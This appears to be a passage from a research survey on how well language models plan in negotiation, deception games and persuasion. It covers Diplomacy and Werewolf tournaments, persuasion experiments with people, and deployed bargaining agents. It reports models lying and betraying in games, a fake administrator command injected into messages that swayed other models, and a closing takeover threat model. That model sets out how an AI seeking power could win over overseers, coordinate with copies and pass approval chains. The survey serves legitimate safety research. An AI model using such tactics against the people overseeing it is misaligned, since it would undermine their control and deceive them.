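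The models used this information poorly. In the two-choice games, a model would have improved its expected score about 95 percent of the time by playing the best response to the belief in its activations. Steering that belief moved the model's choices in the expected direction in only about 70 percent of trials, where chance would give 50. The beliefs also became less reliable as a game went on. By the tenth round, the models' belief changes matched those required by Bayes' rule less than half as closely as at the start. The same decline could occur in a long negotiation.

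In the two-choice games, the prompt told the models to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't reason in writing first. They turned beliefs into moves poorly under this constraint, and the results may understate what a reasoning model can do. Writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' choices a lot but didn't consistently improve their scores. GPT-5.4 benefited more from supplied beliefs in hide-and-seek, but it received the exact belief and had time to reason.

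Researchers could apply the Sokoban method to a trained negotiator. They could probe the cologne buyer before its opening offer to see whether its activations already encode its next offer or a predicted purchase price. They could then change that predicted price in the activations and see whether the opening offer changed too. A change would be direct evidence of a plan that spans several turns.

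### Written reasoning and the actual move

A model's written reasoning may not reveal its actual plan, though reading it seems easier than other ways of finding that plan. The reasoning may well shape the move, because each word can influence the words that follow. But the network can also arrive at the move in other ways and produce text that merely fits it.

Xie and colleagues found that an untrained Qwen2.5-7B often failed to act correctly on its own prediction of its opponent's choice. The model had to write its prediction, then the choice it considered best, then its actual choice. Its best and actual choices matched in all 2,000 decisions, so the reasoning looked consistent. But as seeker, it should have named the option it predicted for its opponent, and it did so in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. As hider, it should have named the other option, and it did so in 959 of 1,000. In both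 roles, it usually named the opposite of its prediction, although that was right only for the hider.

Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. After a different training run, the model's written steps agreed with each other more than 99 percent of the time, but its predictions were worse than always answering "50 percent". Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's activations can also contain more information than its statements include.

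Even a well-written plan doesn't prove that the model followed it, and a model that writes little or no plan may still have planned its move. The negotiators that Hua and colleagues trained wrote less after training and bargained better. A better test is to edit the reasoning and see whether the move changes. *EpiAgent* did this with its model's guesses about the opponent. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues suggest fitting simple programs to a model's moves instead. This needs no access to the reasoning, but it requires many repeated moves in a game with few options, and a negotiation has neither.

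## Tournaments of negotiation and deception games

In a game with several players, a model has to remember who promised what, decide whom to trust, and act on those judgments over many turns. Several groups have run tournaments in which general-purpose models do this without a planner built for the game.

### Diplomacy without a planner

Cicero needed both a planner and training on human games to play Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built a harness (software that connects a model to a game) that lets an ordinary language model play without either.

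The harness turns the board into text. For each unit, it lists the neighboring provinces and who holds them, the nearest enemy units, and the nearest supply centers with the shortest path to each. The model also receives past orders and their results, its own ratings of the other powers from enemy to ally, and a private diary. Players first exchange public or private messages. The model then writes its orders from a prompt that lists every legal move. If a reply is late or invalid, the harness prompts the model again, and if that fails too, it orders the unit to hold its position.

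The researchers benchmarked 13 models. Each played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Games ended in 1925 at the latest, and the score was

score = years survived + supply centers + years left on the clock after a win

With years counted from 1900, France scores 25 + 12 = 37 if it reaches 1925 with 12 centers, and 25 + 18 + 10 = 53 if it wins in 1915 with 18 centers.

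Larger models generally scored higher. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and the open model Kimi-K2 scored highest. o3 led by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Kimi-K2 didn't reason at length before answering, so a model could do well against these opponents without extended reasoning. When the researchers removed negotiation, o3's lead grew to 3.1 points (p = 0.021). They suggest that o3's good relations with other players had made it reluctant to take territory from allies. If so, o3's advantage over Kimi-K2 came from its moves, as Cicero's advantage over people did.

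None of this amounts to expert play. The opponents were small models, which play passively. With the basic instructions, Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model, ordered its units to hold 59 percent of the time. Duffy and colleagues didn't test their models against Cicero or people, and no such match with an unaided reasoning model appears to have been published. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compares how people and models negotiate, not which would win.

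### Lies and broken promises

o3's reputation for deception comes from exhibition games played before the benchmark. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the launch page of the media company behind those games, reports that the most successful of 18 models learned to lie and betray. In Product Hunt's *ai diplomacy* listing, the makers write that o3 lied and backstabbed its way to victory, while Claude Opus 4 refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. A longer account on ElevenReader describes o3 keeping up false alliances for dozens of turns before it attacked. That would be a much longer plan than Cicero's dialogue allowed for. But these accounts describe memorable games and don't count how many o3 won by deception.

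The benchmark paper counts broken promises, but for four other models. In eight games per model, GPT-4o identified France's promises and compared them with France's next orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 percent. All four models broke most of their promises to support another player or join an attack, but kept most of their promises to stay neutral. Some of the broken promises were probably due to incompetence, because the count includes failures to act and the game engine rejected 6 to 14 percent of the models' orders in the benchmark as invalid.

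Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion by replaying one position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey which method to use and ran 20 trials of each method. Mistral-Small played all the other powers, and an attempt counted as a success if a power's rating of Turkey improved at all. Reasoned argument and appeals to empathy or fairness achieved very little. Lies worked 11 percent of the time, and a fake administrator's command inserted into the message worked 31 percent of the time. These results mainly show that Mistral-Small is easy to fool. The researchers chose the tactic, and they measured what the other powers said about Turkey after one round of talks, not whether they stopped attacking it.

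Models also try to deceive without being told to. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulated nuclear crisis in which models could announce one intention and act on another. They used this to deceive and intimidate each other.

### When negotiation makes a model lose ground

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran Diplomacy games with and without negotiation. The table shows what each model held at the end of games with four language-model players.

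| Model | Supply centers, no negotiation | Supply centers, negotiation | Regions, no negotiation | Regions, negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 | 10 | 37 | 18 |
| o1-preview | 15 | 11 | 38 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 17 | 28 | 29 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 7 | 8 | 14 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 5 | 1 | 7 |

Two of the three reasoning models did worse once they could talk. Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupts the chain of thought. The decline seems to have at least one other cause, because disrupted reasoning should have made attacks less successful, but in their data o1's attacks succeeded more often with negotiation (83 percent) than without it (44 percent).

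o1 may instead have negotiated away its chances to expand. It sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, while DeepSeek-R1, which lost no centers, sent roughly equal numbers. Other players accepted 67 percent of o1's proposals, the highest rate of the six models, so o1 was good at getting agreement but gained nothing on the board from it. This resembles the explanation for o3's narrower lead when negotiation was allowed. The totals are whole numbers without margins of error, however, and may come from very few games.

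### Hidden-role games, from 2025 to late 2026

Early results in deception games were poor. *Deception, Persuasion, and Trust* (Bauer, 2025) tested models in Secret Hitler, where a secret minority of fascists tries to pass policies and get its leader elected. Simple rule-based agents matched expert players' votes 86.7 percent of the time, while Llama 3.1 70B matched them 59.7 percent of the time. Models playing fascists gave themselves away, and games were about 40 percent shorter than games between people. Prompting the models to reason step by step or giving them a memory didn't help. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024 and had no reinforcement learning for long reasoning.

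By early 2026, models differed widely in how well they played such games. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 31,472 eight-player games of Werewolf, in which two hidden werewolves try to outlast the villagers. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest ratings and did well as both werewolves and villagers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did badly as the Seer, a villager who has to share private information without attracting suspicion.

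Training on the game itself can improve deception without a planner. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), a model practiced every role in Werewolf and received a reward only for winning. The werewolf team's win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent. Werewolves who survived to the end had posed as a plausible villager role in 59 percent of interactions, compared with 35 percent for those eliminated earlier.

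The newest rankings come from Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. Every night a hidden Demon kills a player, and every day the players vote on whom to execute. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) ran 386 games, each with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, ranked first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. With that gap, it would win about 92 percent of their games.

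In one game, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. An evil teammate whose power would still work after it died privately told the Demon to accuse it, noting that a good player with the right role could later confirm the accusation. The good team executed the teammate, a good player confirmed the accusation, and the Demon became the most trusted player at the table. The evil team won the game.

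In another, Claude Opus 5.5 played an evil character who would become the Demon if the current one died. It worked this out in its private reasoning, then publicly joined the calls to execute the Demon, on the condition that if the game didn't end there, the town would next execute a player who claimed to be the Saint. That player agreed to the deal. The claim was true, and evil wins if the Saint is executed.

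Both schemes depend on predicting how other players will interpret evidence that hasn't appeared yet, and no external component simulated those players' reactions, so the schemes are better evidence of internalized planning than a low opening offer is. But they come from two striking games out of 386, and Patel notes that the games also show limits in the models' long-range strategy. Coordination was probably easier for each model because its teammates were copies of itself rather than strangers.

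### Rankings change with the game and the field

*Game Arena* also includes chess and two-player poker, neither of which involves conversation. The poker tournament covered 900,000 hands. Each pair of models played every deal twice with the cards swapped, which removes much of the luck. Winnings are measured in big blinds (the larger forced bet) per 100 hands.

| Model | Chess rating | Poker winnings |
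|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,297 | +5.5 |
| o3 | 1,009 | +29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +12.8 |

Across these nine models, the two rankings are almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.12). Gemini 3 Pro led in chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. These results show little sign of one general strategic ability that a single score could measure.

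A ranking also depends on who else is playing. In poker, Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, but it came third because it won those matchups so heavily. GPT-5 mini finished last by a wide margin but won 65 percent of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro. No poker program that uses search took part, so these ratings don't show how a model would fare against one.

Small tournaments are even less reliable. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 reasoning models fight over a partly hidden map. The tournament had only 54 matches for 105 possible pairs of models, and Ricci calls the ranking preliminary. The models sent many diplomatic messages but almost never completed a deal.

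### TradeWar: one model with added modules

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) came closer to isolating what a planner adds, because every language-model agent in its tournament used GPT-4o-mini. Six simulated countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade over five years. A signed deal can still fail if the exporter can't deliver, so the tournament scores agents on the health of their economies rather than on reaching agreements.

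The TACTIC agent adds four modules to the model. One records past deals and their outcomes, and another profiles each counterpart's reliability. A planning module sets a main demand, a limit on concessions and a fallback, and the fourth module reviews results.

| Agent | Economic score |
|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted to reason step by step | 57.1 |
| The same, with a memory of the current game | 60.2 |
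| TACTIC with no modules | 51.6 |
| + record of past deals | 55.3 |
| + counterpart profiles | 59.0 |
| + planning step | 63.9 |
| + review of results (full TACTIC) | 68.8 |

The planning step added 4.9 points. A fair estimate of what TACTIC as a whole adds is 11.7 points, its lead over the plain prompted model (68.8 against 57.1). Its lead over the stripped-down TACTIC is larger, at 17.2 points, because that version did worse than the plain prompted model. Kong and colleagues designed both the game and the agent, and they acknowledge that the game favors memory and reflection. The agents also had unequal amounts of compute.

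Learning from results mattered at least as much as planning. Over 20 consecutive games, full TACTIC rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version with the same modules that kept no memory between games reached 65.2. The plain model reached agreement in 75 percent of its negotiations but still ended with a mediocre economy. Similarly, o1 gained acceptance in Diplomacy but not territory.

*TradeWar* does not settle whether reasoning models still need an external planner. GPT-4o-mini is a small 2024 model without reasoning training, the kind of model that planners have helped most. TACTIC's planner also never simulates how a counterpart would respond, so it is closer to the planning prompts in *PieArena* than to search.

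### The planning inside a harness

The models in these tournaments had no game-specific planner, but the Diplomacy harness helped them by computing shortest paths, finding the nearest threats and listing the legal moves. The model still chooses the move, so the harness is not an external planner as defined here, but it does work that a planner would otherwise have to do first. The chess harness in *Game Arena* does not list the legal moves, and weaker models made more illegal moves as games went on. In Ricci's game, about 58 percent of illegal actions came from models losing track of the map or the state of play.

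Prompt writers can go further and rank moves in advance. Duffy and colleagues rewrote their prompts to favor attack, with advice such as "Nearly every hold is a wasted turn." Playing as France, Devstral-Small went from winning 3 of 10 games to winning 9 of 10, an improvement unlikely to be chance even with so few games. The prompt's writers had worked out part of the strategy themselves. The poker prompt in *Game Arena*, written with advice from professional players, likewise includes an instruction to start from game-theoretically optimal play and depart from it only to exploit an opponent.

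Every model in a tournament usually gets the same harness, so the harness's help distorts the rankings less than it distorts conclusions about what a model can do alone. It can still help some models more than others. In Diplomacy, better prompts helped smaller models most, so a tournament with a very helpful harness may make models look more alike than they are.

### A tournament that could settle the question

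A tournament would have to enter the same strong model twice, with and without search, to test whether it still needs a planner. Both entries should have the same seats, harness and opponents. A third entry should run the model without search but with as much computation as the search uses. The opponents should come from different developers than the model that simulates them.

The number of games needed is a practical obstacle. Distinguishing a 60 percent win rate from a 50 percent one takes about 390 games per entry at the usual statistical standards, or nearly 1,200 for all three entries. Patel spent about $20,000 on 386 games, so the test would cost around $60,000 at that rate. Search would add to that cost because it needs extra model calls, and it would have to simulate several opponents instead of the single one in a bargaining game.

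Replaying single positions, as Duffy and colleagues did with Turkey, uses about one-eightieth as many tokens as playing full games. Researchers could run the same position a hundred times with search and a hundred times without, to see whether the other players' orders change. This would miss schemes like the Demon's sacrifice of a teammate, which looks like a loss until several turns later, so at least some games would have to be played to the end.

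## Experiments with people and records of deployed systems

A model can persuade someone without planning how. People often volunteer what they want, and a fact or confident phrase that the model would have used on anyone may change their minds. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) built a game that rules out this kind of success, then relaxed its restrictions in two steps.

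### Revealing some facts and withholding others

In the game, a persuader tries to get a counterpart to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the counterpart knows only five. For example, the persuader may want proposal A, while the counterpart initially prefers C and would prefer B if it knew all nine effects. To win, the persuader has to reveal two of the four missing effects and withhold the other two.

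The counterpart in the first experiment was a program that always picked the best proposal for its assigned preferences, given the facts it had. It answered questions about those preferences and facts but gave no information unprompted, and rhetoric did not affect its choices. The persuader could see the program's preferences and facts in one condition and had to ask about them in the other.

Luck rarely wins this game. A persuader who reveals n facts at random, with repeats allowed, succeeds with probability

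(7/9)^n × [1 − 2 × (6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance that both helpful ones then come out. The result peaks at 7.5 percent, when n is 6.

Moore and colleagues tested the April 2025 version of o3. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded, with the number of games in parentheses.

| Counterpart | Persuader | Preferences hidden | Preferences shown |
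|---|---|---|---|
| Rational program | Person | 29% (202) | 22% (199) |
| Rational program | o3 | 6% (about 200) | 65% (about 200) |
| Person with assigned preferences | Person | 34% (44) | 35% (62) |
| Person with assigned preferences | o3 | 51% (43) | 66% (35) |
| Person with their own preferences | Person | 37% (57) | 54% (48) |
| Person with their own preferences | o3 | 43% (23) | 94% (18) |

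o3 did no better than chance against the program with hidden preferences. It revealed 5.3 facts and asked 4.7 questions per game, while people revealed 2.5 and asked 6.1. In one game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It did not ask about the program's preferences on those two effects until its fourth message, and both preferences were negative.

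When o3 could see the preferences, it won 65 percent of games, far more than people did. To win, it had to work out which facts would change the program's choice and which would spoil the result. So o3 could plan a message for a counterpart whose preferences it knew, but it failed to find out what it needed to know. This failure is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The researchers note that limited working memory or the program's uncooperative manner could also explain it.

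In the car sale described earlier, sellers did not benefit from knowing the buyer's priorities. The results probably differ because one well-chosen message can win this game, while a deal with ten terms takes a series of trades.

### A choice between asking and telling

The missing step may be easy to supply. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) had already tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, in the game against the program. The model won 78 percent of games when it could see the preferences. When it couldn't, it won between 10 and 20 percent (the paper's figures differ), while people won 29 percent.

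The researchers then changed the format so that on every turn the model had to choose explicitly between asking about the counterpart and revealing a fact. When preferences were hidden, o1-preview won 80 percent of games in this format. DeepSeek-R1 also improved, but models without reasoning training did not. Hinting that the model might want to ask questions had made little difference.

The new format, like the trade template in the car sale, is barely an external planner. Its success suggests that o1-preview could plan but had a habit of talking before asking. The evidence is thin because the researchers played only 20 games in the new format and the 2026 paper doesn't repeat the test with o3.

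### The same game with people

In the second experiment, 152 people played the counterpart with preferences the researchers assigned, and earned $1 whenever they chose the best proposal. In the third, 79 people played with their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

o3 now had a higher success rate than human persuaders in every condition, though its lead was statistically significant only when it could see the preferences. When it couldn't, it still won 51 percent of the games with assigned preferences, while asking only 0.4 questions per game. People apparently volunteered much of what the program had made persuaders ask for.

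Volunteered information can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation, and the facts o3 revealed would have led the program to choose o3's proposal in only 2 percent of those same games. Part of the gap arose because the program kept its first choice when new facts left two proposals equally good, whereas a person could switch to the persuader's choice without being worse off. People's choices were never worse for them than the program's would have been, and in 19 percent of games they were better. Persuaders could also try to change what people valued, as when o3 argued in one conversation that tight safety controls often hide problems.

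The 94 percent in the last row of the table is 17 of 18 games. The researchers discarded 65 other games in that condition because the counterpart's initial choice didn't match the survey. Counterparts made that choice before hearing from the persuader, so o3 could not have influenced which games counted. Its lead also remained significant under a looser rule, but 18 games are too few to show how large the lead is.

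Neither o3 nor human persuaders needed much planning to persuade people in these games, so a high persuasion score is weak evidence that a model can plan, and failure against the program is equally weak evidence that a model is unpersuasive.

### How much a persuader says

Larger experiments suggest that much of AI's persuasive effect comes from how much information it supplies. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with people in the United Kingdom. The experiments had 76,977 participants, and the persuasive conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes.

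Each model's prompt contained one of eight strategies. An instruction to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, and an instruction to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Deep canvassing, which relies on asking about people's experiences and listening, did worse than the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. So asking questions before making a case, which o3 tended not to do in the game, did not make the models more persuasive here.

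Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 percent of the variation between conditions. Information about the person being persuaded mattered much less. Telling a model the person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age and politics, added only 0.43 points on average. A plan tailored to one person should benefit from such details, so these models probably made similar arguments to everyone.

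Conversation worked better than a single 200-word message, by 41 percent for GPT-4o. That could reflect planning over several turns, but a conversation also leaves room for more facts, and the experiment didn't separate the two effects.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the effect of volume more directly. Their AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, beat randomly chosen online workers by 8.2 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Forty-three of the debaters returned after eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. The researchers also tested an AI held to the debaters' message length and speed.

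| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Unrestricted AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

The restricted AI only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion closely (R² = 0.89), and better than the number of accurate claims did. Most of the AI's lead therefore came from how much it could say rather than from a better plan. It also replied in under a second on average, which left almost no time to write out a chain of reasoning first.

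The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a total of four or five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their claims better or adapted them more to the listener, both of which require planning.

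The researchers also told the models to rely on facts, because that strategy had done best in the 2025 experiments. In this sense, part of the plan came from outside the model, as it did when prompt writers told Diplomacy models to attack.

### Picking the best of twelve replies

The 2025 experiments also included a simple external planner. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from what both sides had said so far, how persuasive a conversation would turn out to be. At each turn, the talking model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to lead to the most persuasive conversation. This resembles a board-game program that picks moves using value estimates without searching further ahead.

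With two open Llama models, the planner added 2.32 points. It raised the effect of the 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 to 9 points, matching GPT-4o without the planner. With commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the average gain was only 0.63 points. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter much. Lack of variety also weakened the bargaining search of Liu, Wang and colleagues when it drafted messages independently. And because all the drafts followed the same assigned strategy, the planner couldn't switch strategies, for example from storytelling to evidence.

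Supplying more information accounts for only part of the planner's benefit. With the Llama models, the planner added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would explain about 0.35 of the 2.32-point gain. The rest may come from choosing better claims or making them at better times. However, the 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts and may not apply here.

Few experiments have tested a planner on people, and this one is far larger than the human studies of GRAIL and GDP-Zero. But it didn't include reasoning models such as o3 or DeepSeek-R1, or give the unaided models the extra computation that the planner used.

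### Losing trust over ten questions

A persuader who deals with the same person repeatedly has more reason to plan, because a false claim now can reduce trust later. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten quiz questions while a partner argued for one of two answers. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding, and was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

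When Claude argued for an answer, people chose it 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent when a human partner did. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, the rates were 45.7 percent for Claude and 35.4 percent for humans. Each question took about two turns, which left little room for planning. Claude also wrote 70 words per question while human partners wrote 14, so the amount of text may again explain the difference.

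Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no sign of protecting its credibility across the quiz. Its lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each later question. When someone stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's argument for the wrong one, their later agreement with Claude dropped from 72.6 to 60.5 percent. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet isn't a reasoning model, so a newer reasoning model might manage its reputation better.

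The researchers' analysis of the wording pointed to absolute terms such as "completely" as an explanation, but this doesn't seem to hold generally. In the 2026 experiments, the AI used fewer such terms than people did and still won. DeepSeek v3 used them more often than Claude but had no significant overall lead over human partners. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also found large differences between studies and attributes much of this to context.

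### Months after a short conversation

The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

In a test of donations, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

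Lasting influence would probably require returning to the same person, staying consistent with earlier claims and waiting for the right moment to ask for something. These experiments didn't test that. Their stakes were also low, since participants lost nothing by changing a survey answer and at most £1 by donating. The results show that AI can shift opinions quickly, but they are little evidence of whether it could keep someone's cooperation once cooperating requires a real sacrifice.

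### A price negotiator for hotels

Deployed systems deal with people who have more at stake. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that Alibaba's travel platform Fliggy uses to ask hotel managers for lower prices. The agent runs on Qwen3-32B and follows a written procedure that sets out the stages of the negotiation.

The researchers trained it with a method called REPO. A reward model that learned from people's preferences between replies gives each reply a score. A language-model judge and a set of automatic rules then adjust that score:

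reward = preference score × (1 ± adjustment / 100)

The adjustment ranges from −100 to 100. The formula uses a plus sign for positive preference scores and a minus sign for negative ones, so good behavior raises the final score in both cases. A reply with a preference score of 2 gets a final score of 3 if the adjustment is +50 and 1 if it is −50. The judge checks, among other things, whether the agent follows the procedure, and the rules catch mistakes such as mixing up prices.

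In a live test covering 9,653 conversations, Fliggy compared the agent with its existing dialogue system.

| | Existing system | Agent trained with REPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel replied to the opening message | 46.7% | 58.9% |
| Price requests that succeeded | 19.3% | 25.3% |

Zeng and colleagues describe the new system's success rate of about 25 percent as comparable to that of human staff. Dividing successes by replies gives 41 percent for the old system and 43 percent for the new one, so most of the improvement could come from getting more managers to reply rather than from better bargaining. This calculation is rough because one conversation can cover several price requests.

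Much of the planning also came from people. Staff wrote the procedure, and when the agent negotiated only one of several requests, they added a penalty to the judge's instructions and trained the agent further. Training rewarded individual replies, not whether the hotel eventually lowered its price. The old system had a different design, and the paper doesn't describe that system's parts in detail. The test therefore shows that a trained model can do this job commercially, but not whether it plans the negotiation itself or would do better with a separate planner.

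### Agents bargaining for their users

For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025 about things they wanted to buy or sell, and each employee had a budget of $100. Claude agents then listed the items, made offers and closed deals on Slack. They had no set negotiation protocol and could not consult their users. In the one market where employees exchanged the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

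The company also ran three trial markets with the same people and items. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12, and for the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65 and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The users didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated deals by both models as almost equally fair, and 11 of the 28 who had Opus in one of these two markets and Haiku in the other preferred their results with Haiku.

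Some users told their agents to bargain hard. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, mainly because they had set higher asking prices to begin with, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. A general instruction to be firm therefore achieved little here, which is relevant to whether training mostly teaches models to be firm. However, the users chose their own instructions, and "negotiate hard" is much vaguer than telling a buyer exactly what to offer first and how slowly to raise the offer.

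Single models can therefore handle small, real transactions from the first offer to the final agreement. Opus and Haiku differ in many ways besides planning, so the price gap doesn't show how Opus got better deals. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic deliberately didn't make the market very competitive.

### Influence campaigns with human planners

People did the planning in the clearest recent cases of hostile use. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the campaigns worked.

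The Russian operators set up a fake research organization in Latin America and recruited local staff, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The staff, not ChatGPT, seem to have produced most of the organization's published research. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts used ChatGPT mostly for reports to their superiors.

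The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or republished nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. ChatGPT helped them improve the articles, prepare pitches to editors and write batches of social media comments. The comments drew little attention, but one of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. NPR reports that stories placed in established media generally reached more people than fake accounts did.

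In both campaigns, the operators apparently chose the targets, invented the cover identities and decided whom to approach, while the language model supplied text. OpenAI remarked that the operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". They are a kind of hybrid system, with people as the external planner. The operators may have worked this way because they were used to it, and the campaigns don't show that a model couldn't have planned them.

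The record is also incomplete because OpenAI sees only what people ask its own models to do. It would not see a separate planning program or a model running on the operators' own computers. Its account covers only campaigns it caught, and a more capable system might have avoided detection. Romance scams would be a better place to look for sustained planning, because the scammer may have to keep one victim's trust for weeks. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of them.

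## What takeover scenarios would require of a social planner

People planned the Russian and Iranian campaigns, and the campaigns had limited aims. An AI system that tried to gain power for itself would have to do its own planning and also win over people who could stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments, uses "loss of control" for the most serious outcomes, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. The report lists persuasion, deception, theory of mind and carrying out plans as separate abilities that could contribute. A system would need to combine several of these over long periods in real settings.

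No such takeover has happened, so the scenarios are arguments about what might be possible. The available evidence is only about the smaller social tasks within them.

### Six social tasks

Nobody has measured how much planning these tasks need, so the two middle columns are estimates.

| Task | Lookahead | Opponent model | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade one person once | A few turns at most | What convinces most people | Experiments with people |
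| Keep one person's trust for months | Short for most messages, long for deciding when to ask for something | One person, revised as they change | Ten-question quiz experiment, companion apps |
| Bargain with an institution | Many steps, often fixed by procedure | Several people, and who can veto | Bargaining studies, hotel price talks |
| Build a coalition | Many turns | Each member, and what each expects of the others | Diplomacy and hidden-role games |
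| Keep stories consistent across contacts | Little | Who knows what, and who talks to whom | Diplomacy, in part |
| Coordinate with other AI systems | Depends on the joint task | Nearly exact if the others are copies | Self-play, games with copies as teammates |

An AI system may need less planning than expected to maintain a long relationship with a person. Tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some users have become strongly dependent on them. An app can create that dependence by being pleasant every day. Planning ahead matters more when the system's goal requires the person to make a sacrifice, because the system then has to judge when to ask.

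Simulating every message wouldn't help much with that judgment. At ten exchanges a day, six months contain about 1,800 replies. If an opponent model misjudged the chances of each reply by only a tenth of a percentage point, the errors could add up to 1.8 under the error bound discussed in the theory section. The scale ends at 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. A planner for relationships would need to work in larger steps, such as a week at a time, which the planners described so far don't do.

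In an institution, a planner has to convince more people. If five officials must each approve a request, and each independently agrees with probability 0.6, the request succeeds about 8 percent of the time. Raising the probability to 0.7 more than doubles that, to 17 percent. A chain of approvals blocks most attempts, but it also magnifies small gains in persuasiveness. Written procedures can make an institution easier to predict than a person. The evidence from real institutions is mostly about single requests. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation. Such a complaint takes one good letter rather than a long negotiation.

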